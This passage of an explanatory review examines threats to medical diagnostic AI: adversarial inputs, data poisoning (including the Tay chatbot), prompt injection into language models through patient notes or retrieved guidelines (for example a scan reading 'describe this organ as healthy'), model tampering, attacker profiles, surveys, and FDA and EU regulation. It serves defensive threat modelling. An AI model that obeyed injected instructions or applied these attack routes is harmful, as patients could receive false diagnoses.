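The distinction between changing the input and changing the model is clearest for a classifier with fixed parameters that receives one patient's signal at a time. It is less clear for systems that keep learning, and for language models that read shared text. It can also be hard to distinguish an adversarial example from a false measurement.

One objection is that a single intrusion may give an attacker both kinds of access. Programs on the same computer are not supposed to reach each other's memory, but hardware flaws sometimes allow it. Bagley and colleagues describe Spectre and Meltdown, which let one program read another's memory, and Rowhammer, which let a program alter stored values it had no permission to change. Malware on a phone that receives a patient's readings and runs the model might be able to read the parameters, change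 them and falsify the readings.

This objection shows that one attacker can have several capabilities, which a threat model can list, but the capabilities are still different. After such an intrusion, the clinic would have to restore the model and also remeasure any patients whose data might be false, because neither step alone would fix both the altered model and the false readings in patients' records. The distinction is less useful for predicting what this attacker will do, because they can choose whichever method is harder to detect.

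The distinction is harder to apply to online learners, because altering their input can also change their parameters. Consider a monitor that learns a wearer's normal heart rate by averaging the last 1,000 readings. If 950 readings are 70 beats a minute and an attacker changes the other 50 to 120, the learned normal rises from 70 to 72.5. How much this matters depends on how often the system updates and how much weight it gives each new reading. The distinction still applies to a model that retrains once a month, because its parameters are fixed between updates.

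Attackers have used this route outside medicine. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. In another case, people submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing service, causing it to misclassify that family. As with other data poisoning, signing the model would not have revealed either attack.

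Language models also weaken the distinction because they receive data and instructions through the same channel, whereas a conventional classifier treats its input only as data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to an old flaw in databases that let attackers hide commands in ordinary text fields. An instruction in a patient's note or a retrieved document can therefore change how the model behaves without changing any stored weight. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, altering the hidden prompt did about as much damage to two general models as retraining them on harmful answers.

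There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At each layer, let z represent the current token when the model has read no earlier text, and let z_C represent the same token after the model has read the text C. The model multiplies z_C by the layer's weights W. It would get the same result from z if its weights were

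W′ = W + W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Multiplying W′ by z gives Wz_C. The formula for W′ is the one Han and colleagues used to plant false facts, with k and u both equal to z and v′ equal to Wz_C. Goldwaser and colleagues proved that if the scale of each layer's output is also adjusted, a whole network with altered weights and no prompt can match the original network with the prompt, provided that certain internal values aren't zero. They confirmed this on versions of Google's Gemma 3, where the altered model's predictions were almost identical to those of the original model with the prompt.

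Despite the equivalence, a malicious prompt is not model tampering. The computer never stores W′, and the required change differs for each new token. *Learning without training* (2025), which analyses the same effect, calls these updates "implicit" because the computer never calculates them. The model's files keep their original hashes, and the effect ends when the text is removed from the input. The distinction therefore describes what an inspector would find on the disk, but it doesn't reliably show how much a language model's behaviour can change.

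For language models, where the text is stored may matter more. An instruction in one patient's note affects answers about that patient. An altered guideline in a hospital database can affect everyone whose question leads the model to retrieve it, much as an altered system prompt affects every user of an app. Both resemble model tampering in how many people they affect and how long they last. Vassilev and colleagues still list control of outside resources separately from control of the model, which is sensible because the defences differ. A hospital could sign its approved prompts and guidelines to detect changes, but it would have to sign the model as well.

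Text can mislead a model in the same two ways as signals. If a scan contains the words "describe this organ as healthy", a model might follow them, but a doctor would ignore them and read the scan correctly, so the model's error is like one caused by an adversarial example. A plausible but false test result in a record is a false measurement, because it could mislead a doctor as well as the model.

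Asking what a competent doctor would conclude works less well as a test when doctors disagree. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialists often interpret the same image differently, and that an attacker could choose borderline cases to make tampering harder to detect. Suppose six out of ten radiologists see disease in an original image and only four see it after a slight alteration. The attack has partly exploited the model and partly changed the evidence, so the share of radiologists whose diagnosis changes would describe it better than calling it one or the other.

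An attacker can also change the result after the model has produced it, which Pauling and colleagues include among the points of attack. If the model correctly reports fibrillation and somebody changes the report to "normal" before it reaches the doctor, both θ and x are intact. Signing the model and authenticating the sensor would not reveal the change, so the clinic would also have to authenticate the report.

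## Which attackers have which access, and do device rules account for them?

The people who can most easily alter a patient's readings usually can't see the model's parameters, while the companies that hold the parameters may never meet the patient. A realistic threat model therefore starts by identifying the attacker and what their position lets them read or change.

### Who might attack, and what they can reach

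Ono and colleagues described four groups who might attack an ECG system: patients, hospital staff, device manufacturers, and outside organisations such as insurers and pharmacies. In *SoK*, Chang and colleagues gave a similar list for medical AI in general, leaving out manufacturers but including criminals, medical researchers, rival companies and the cloud companies that run models for hospitals. The table combines the main profiles.

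| Attacker | Likely motive | Access to the patient's signal | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Avoiding costs or stigma, or getting time off work | Wears the device and reports some data | Sees some results |
| Clinical staff | Billing for unnecessary care | Handle the device and the data | See the outputs, and perhaps the parameters |
| Device manufacturer | Sharing the profits of a hospital's fraud | Can build hidden hardware into the device | Depends on whether it also makes the model |
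| Cloud company | Extracting patients' records | Receives the data it analyses | May control the model or its training data |
| Insurer | Profits that depend on diagnoses | Very little without an accomplice | Very little without an accomplice |
| Criminal | Ransom, or sometimes political harm | Has to break in | Has to break in |

Manufacturers have the most freedom to alter a device. Ono and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could install a circuit that stays inactive until a network signal triggers it to add false heartbeats. They call this a type of backdoor, but it is input manipulation because the model would be unchanged.

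Insurers have perhaps the strongest financial motive and the least access. Both sets of researchers expect insurers to work with someone else and warn that conspirators can pool their knowledge and access. For example, an insurer could pay a technician who handles the recordings. In a threat model that considers each attacker separately, the insurer would appear harmless and the technician might appear to have no reason to cheat.

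Researchers usually treat a cloud company as "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the service correctly but tries to learn patients' private information. That assumption covers only read access, but a cloud company that controls the model could also change the diagnoses.

Ono and colleagues used equipment that was cheap and easy to buy, but they thought hospital staff were best placed to carry out their attack, because only staff might have both the device and the model's parameters. This reasoning doesn't extend to false measurements, because a patient can produce them without the parameters by wearing someone else's chest strap or lending their own to a healthy friend.

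### What health workers think is feasible

Chang and colleagues asked 106 American health workers how feasible it would be for each type of attacker to gain certain kinds of access on their own. The scale ran from 1 ("nearly impossible") to 7 ("very feasible"), so 4 is the midpoint. These are the average ratings for the three kinds of access that matter most here:

| Attacker | Reaching the parameters or architecture | Altering the model's inputs | Reaching or altering training data |
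|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.96 | 2.40 | 2.19 |
| Healthcare practitioner | 3.25 | 4.58 | 4.78 |
| Cloud company | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.92 |
| Healthcare organisation, including insurers | 3.59 | 4.01 | 4.16 |
| Healthcare researcher | 3.75 | 4.34 | 4.10 |
| Rival company | 3.52 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Criminal | 4.94 | 5.18 | 5.14 |

The first two columns differ most for practitioners. Respondents thought a doctor or nurse could probably alter the data but would find it harder to reach the parameters. This fits the view that more people can manipulate inputs than can carry out white-box attacks or tamper with the model. Cloud companies are the only group that respondents rated higher for reaching the parameters than for altering the data, but the gap of 0.16 is too small to mean much.

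Criminals received the highest rating in every column, above people who work with the data every day. The respondents may have been thinking of well-publicised break-ins at hospitals, but a criminal who can break into a hospital may not know which file holds the parameters or how to change a diagnosis without being noticed.

These ratings are perceptions, and most respondents were not security specialists. Of the 106, about a quarter were nurses, 12% were doctors, and only one was a healthcare IT administrator. Chang and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most had come across AI in patient-record software (64.2%) or administrative work (47.2%), and relatively few in medical imaging. Their opinions about who handles patient data probably deserve more weight than their opinions about who can reach a model's parameters. The question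 about parameters also didn't distinguish between reading them and changing them.

The low rating for patients altering inputs is surprising, since a patient can disturb a wearable sensor without a password. Respondents may have imagined a patient breaking into hospital records instead. They gave patients 4.93 for obtaining an AI system's recommendations, so they thought patients had some access to these systems. Chang and colleagues conclude that threat models should pay more attention to people and organisations with existing access to systems or data. That is sensible for a hospital's image store, but it could lead a designer to underestimate the threat from a patient wearing a heart monitor at home.

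### What companies allow outsiders to do

A 2023 survey of 271 people who build AI systems, about 15% of them in health care, gives better evidence about access to models. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the respondents' answers about what outsiders could read, submit or change with the assumptions in published attacks.

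| Attack | What the attacker needs, or what studies assume | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| White-box adversarial example | Access to the model and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% gave outsiders both |
| Black-box adversarial example | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 34.6% gave outsiders both |
| Black-box adversarial example, by number of queries | 8 of 11 studies needed 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% set a limit in that range |
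| Data poisoning | 13 of 16 studies altered 10–30% of the training data | At most 10.7% took that share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoor planted through training data | Access to the training data and later to the inputs | 4.7% gave outsiders both |

Grosse and colleagues concluded that all the attacks they examined were possible in practice, but researchers often give attackers too much access. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most studies assumed something in between. A quarter of the practitioners surveyed gave outsiders no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Another quarter skipped at least one of the questions about this access, so the true shares could be higher than those in the table.

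Grosse and colleagues' survey counted a company's employees and clients separately from outside third parties. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is a client, so the 4.1% figure doesn't show how many hospital staff could read a model's parameters. The figure leaves out insiders like the one Ono and colleagues describe.

Outsiders may also be able to reach a model or its training data indirectly. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) further trained a model from a third party, which gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the original. Some companies kept their training data private but had collected much of it from public sources, where someone could have altered it first.

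Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be greater than their results suggest, because people can report only the access routes they know about. For example, a practitioner whose model's parameters had leaked unnoticed would have reported that outsiders could not access them.

### Why test against an unlikely attacker?

White-box tests show how badly a model can fail, so they are useful even though few companies expose their models' parameters. A survey of access estimates how many attackers could make a model fail that way.

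The FDA asks manufacturers to judge how easily somebody could exploit a weakness, because they cannot calculate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data as they might for a part that wears out. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can assume the worst case and add suitable protections, or justify a milder assumption that will hold throughout the device's life. The FDA adds that if a tester exploits a weakness, real attackers are likely to find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

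Grosse and colleagues accept part of this argument. They point out that a company can easily change its query limit, so a security assessment shouldn't depend on one. Suppose an attack needs 500 queries and a vendor allows 100. The model is safe from that attack only until the vendor raises the limit to 500 for a large customer, which requires no change to the model's parameters.

Worst-case testing still has a drawback if it determines where researchers spend their effort, because an attack that requires the model's parameters and thousands of queries may receive more study than a replayed recording, which requires neither. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attackers who can make fewer than 100 queries, or who, like many patients, can submit data but never see the result.

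### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented attacks on health care have stopped systems from working. The FDA cites WannaCry, ransomware that affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Chang and colleagues describe malware that kept hospitals in Illinois from submitting insurance claims. None of these attacks involved a manipulated diagnosis.

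Other well-known cases concern weaknesses or precautions. In 2013, former US Vice President Dick Cheney revealed that he had had his pacemaker's wireless function turned off because he feared somebody might use it to stop his heart. Elnawawy and colleagues mention this case alongside security breaches that led to a widespread recall of pacemakers, but pacemakers treat patients rather than diagnose them.

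Medical fraud is common enough to show a real motive. Chang and colleagues cite an American case with 193 defendants, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners or other medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in actual losses. But a dishonest clinic can bill for a service it never provided, which is simpler than altering a scan to fool a model. Attacks on diagnostic models may become more attractive if insurers start using those models to check claims.

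In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports to the FDA about machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% described injuries. The most common specific complaint was poor image quality (421 reports), followed by false negative results (103) and high readings (73). In one case, a Bluetooth fault caused a heart monitor to miss an arrhythmia. In another, an AI algorithm classified an episode of atrial fibrillation as false.

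These reports show that false data and missed diagnoses already reach patients by accident. None of the reports describes an attack, but they can't rule one out, because a patient or manufacturer who saw only the wrong result would probably report a malfunction. Investigators would need the original signal, or a record of who had changed it, to tell an attack from a malfunction.

Mitra and colleagues also found recalls that manufacturers issued because an attack was possible. One covered more than 64,000 insulin pumps that an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect to and control. The recall notice is evidence of write access to a treatment device, but it doesn't show that anybody used that access.

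### Weak points around 20 cleared devices

Elnawawy and colleagues examined whether manufacturers look for weaknesses in the equipment that supplies data to their models. They chose 20 of the 521 entries on the FDA's 2022 list of authorised machine-learning devices, covering 13 medical specialties. Half were software sold alone, and half were software sold with its own hardware. For each one, they looked for published attacks on that type of model and for known weaknesses in the sensors, cameras and scanners that could connect to it.

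Nine of the 20 could connect to equipment with a known weakness, such as an endoscope camera, an X-ray machine or a portable ECG monitor. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known weakness in the sensors for another four, and the remaining seven used no sensors from other companies. Some weaknesses required the attacker to be nearby, but others could be exploited over the internet.

They found no mention of any security guideline in the manufacturer's documents for 11 of the 20 devices. Manufacturers who did consider security rarely looked beyond their own product. The developers of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, for instance, assessed its software for malware and several other threats, but did not assess the camera that supplies its images. That camera came with the outdated Windows 7 computer mentioned earlier.

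This is good evidence that public documents overlook connected equipment. It is weaker evidence about the devices themselves, because Elnawawy and colleagues did not attack any of the 20 devices, and a manufacturer may have done an assessment without describing it in the summary that the FDA publishes.

The researchers sometimes had to guess what kind of model a device used, because its maker had not said. The 2025 paper by Mitra and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier review, lists different model types for several of the same products. The review lists two types of neural network for one insulin-dosing program, while Mitra and colleagues' best guess is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Without knowing the type of model, an outsider can't be sure which published attacks apply to it.

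Manufacturers seem to be improving. The earlier review found that for more than 80% of devices, manufacturers either gave no information about their security assessment or used an inadequate method. By April 2025, Mitra and colleagues found this for over 65% of devices. They also found that no device summary before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, but that a growing number of recent ones did. Some of the drop could come from changes in how the researchers judged adequacy.

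### Why common risk assessments miss these weaknesses

Elnawawy and colleagues blame the methods as well as the manufacturers. They considered four that engineers often use:

| Method | What it does | Main problem for a connected diagnostic system |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Rates a threat by its damage, how easily attackers can find, exploit and repeat it, and how many users it affects | Doesn't show how a weak sensor endangers the rest of the system |
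| STRIDE | Sorts threats into six types, such as spoofing, tampering and denial of service | Labels every falsified reading as tampering, however the attacker did it |
| FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) | Lists how each component could fail and what would follow | Doesn't trace how a weakness in one component spreads to the model |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Scores the severity of a software flaw | Gives a loss of service the same score in a glucose system as on a website |

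None of the four covers how easy the damage would be to repair or who would be responsible for repairing it, and only DREAD includes the number of people affected.

The criticism rests on argument and a single example, the glucose system. Elnawawy and colleagues did not test how much analysts miss when they use each method, and they acknowledge that CVSS was never meant to be a complete risk assessment. An analyst who drew the whole system, from sensor to doctor, and applied STRIDE to every link would find the Bluetooth link, though STRIDE alone would not reveal that a second weakness, in the phone, makes the attack easier. Much of the problem may therefore come from how narrowly analysts draw the system.

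### Working backwards from the harm

Mitra and colleagues propose an alternative based on STPA-Sec, a method that treats a security failure as a loss of control over a whole system. It represents the system as layers, each controlling the one below and receiving feedback from it. In the glucose system, the software controls the pump, the pump changes the patient's glucose, and the sensor reports the result to the software, so a false reading breaks the feedback loop.

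Their version for medical devices has five main steps:

1. The analyst draws the layers and the data that passes between them, starting from a general template.
2. Questionnaires establish which other devices can connect, how they communicate, who checks the data and what software they depend on.
3. Search tools look for known weaknesses in those devices and published attacks on that type of model.
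4. The analyst chooses a harm and the action that would cause it, such as dangerously low glucose and an excessive dose of insulin.
5. A language model suggests how an attacker could get from a known weakness to that action, and the analyst checks the suggestion.

Applying the method to an insulin-dosing program linked a weakness in a patient's home internet router to an overdose. An engineer who assessed only the program would have had no reason to consider the router. The method's main advantage is that it connects write access in one company's product to a harm caused by another's.

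Evidence that the method works better than others is still limited. One of the search tools found relevant attacks for four of the five devices Mitra and colleagues tried it on. They did not carry out the suggested attack on the insulin program or compare their results with those of analysts using STRIDE or FMEA. The language model also does not account for existing protections, so the manufacturer has to discard any attacks those protections already block.

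Some of the suggested steps may also be unnecessary. The attack on the insulin program includes inferring private details about the patient from the model, but in Elnawawy and colleagues' experiment, false high readings alone often produced a false high prediction. Listing unnecessary steps could make a weakness look harder to exploit than it is.

The method focuses on false data supplied during use. Mitra and colleagues plan to add other attacks on machine learning, but for now a manufacturer would need to assess poisoning and model tampering separately.

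### What the FDA asks manufacturers to consider

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, from February 2026, addresses much of the criticism about connected equipment. Elnawawy and colleagues had criticized earlier guidance for concentrating on the links between medical devices and computer networks, but the new guidance also applies to devices without a network connection. The FDA defines a "medical device system" to include the hospital networks, other devices and update servers that a device connects to, and it recommends a threat model that covers all of them.

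It also gives an example of a suitable assumption about the attacker. Because hospital networks are hostile, manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the network and can "alter, drop, and replay packets", the small units in which networks carry data. This is write access to the signal on its way to the model. The assumption covers replacing an ECG with an earlier recording and intercepting CT scans, as Mirsky and colleagues did, but not attacks at the sensor, such as moving an electrode.

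The FDA asks for the threat model to also include risks from suppliers, manufacturing, maintenance and updates. An attacker at one of these stages might be able to alter the sensor, the software or the model's parameters before the hospital receives them.

How much security work a device needs depends on its role. In the FDA's example, a thermometer that connects to nothing may need only a few protections, but the same thermometer needs much more attention if it connects to a network or helps to control a treatment. A glucose sensor that guides an insulin pump would also need much more attention, even though it contains no AI.

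These recommendations are not binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes. But American law does require makers of "cyber devices", broadly devices with software that can connect to the internet, to have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

The FDA covers threats to AI more directly in a separate draft guidance from January 2025. According to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, these threats include data poisoning, model theft and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to infer private information. Mitra and colleagues say the draft also lists evasion, which means fooling a trained model with altered inputs. In October 2026, the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft and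 stressed that its proposals were not requirements.

A manufacturer would need both the cybersecurity guidance and the AI draft to cover the attacks on a diagnostic system. Evasion testing usually involves looking for inputs that the model misreads, so it would miss a replayed healthy ECG. The cybersecurity guidance covers replay through its assumption of a hostile network, but a manufacturer might assign that guidance to its network engineers and the AI draft to the people who train the model.

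### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the security of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Grosse and colleagues point out that the article names poisoning and evasion. Under the Act's original timetable, the article applies to AI in medical devices from August 2027, so it did not yet bind their makers in December 2026.

The table gives examples of the threats in each document and the access that an attacker would need.

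| Document | Status in December 2026 | Examples of threats | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final but not binding | Altering or replaying data on a network; interference by a supplier | Write access to the signal in transit; write access to the device or its software |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Draft | Data poisoning; evasion; model theft | Write access to training data; write access to inputs; query access to the model or read access to its parameters |
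| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet in application for medical devices | Data poisoning; evasion | Write access to training data; write access to inputs |

Article 15 requires technical measures against these attacks only "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that phrase crucial because they found in their survey that companies differ widely in the access they allow. For example, outsiders have little chance to poison a model trained entirely on one hospital's records, but a database administrator at the hospital still could.

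General security knowledge may not be enough to decide what is appropriate for each device. In the survey, practitioners who knew more about security did not give outsiders significantly less access to their models or data, which Grosse and colleagues see as a reason for regulation. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that when a manufacturer designs the model, it may also not know which equipment will supply the data, because customers can connect many different sensors and phones.
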